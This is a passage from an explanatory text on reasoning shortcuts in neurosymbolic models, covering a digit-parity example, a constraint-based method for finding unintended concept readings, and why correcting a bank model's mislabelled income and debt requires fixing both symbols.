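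If developers leave out the concept labels and let the model learn its final layer too, the concepts and the rules can both be wrong. The overview calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. Suppose a model has to output 1 if two digits add up to an odd number and 0 otherwise, and its training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. It could represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second digit's value from the first's. That works on the training data, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1 instead of 1. Labels for the concepts would help, but the model could still learn the wrong rule.

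### Whether explicit symbols make errors easier to fix

Defenders of neurosymbolic systems, such as Marra and colleagues, can reply that these errors at least involve named concepts, so people can find and correct them. Anyone who sees the words "red light" beside a picture of a pedestrian can tell that the system has made a mistake. The cause may be equally strange when an ordinary network stops for the same pedestrian, but researchers would first have to work out what its hidden units mean.

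Explicit rules also let developers look for shortcuts before they train a model. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, wrote a program that searches for unintended readings that fit a set of rules. In one example, a system has to read images of the digits 0 to 3, and the only rules are that the 0 and the 3 add up to 3, and so do the 1 and the 2. If each digit must get a different number, eight readings fit. Telling the system which image is the 0 leaves two readings, and also telling it which is the 1 leaves only the correct one.

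A second program adds such facts automatically until only the intended reading fits. Takemura and colleagues also prove that checking for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules. Their programs need explicit rules and a developer who can state the intended reading, so they cannot check a system that learns its own rules.

Once a system is in use, someone still has to compare its symbols with the world to find a shortcut, because its outputs look right. Developers can do this by labelling a sample of inputs. If the network has only swapped two concepts, they can then swap the names back. Renaming cannot repair a network that has merged two concepts, because the network no longer distinguishes them.

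Correcting a single case can also go wrong. The applicant whom the bank's network recorded as having an income of 14 and no debt would notice the income first. If the bank corrected only the income, the formula would give 30 − 0 − 10 = 20, and the bank would grant a loan it should refuse. The two wrong symbols had cancelled each other out, so the bank would have to correct both before running the formula again.
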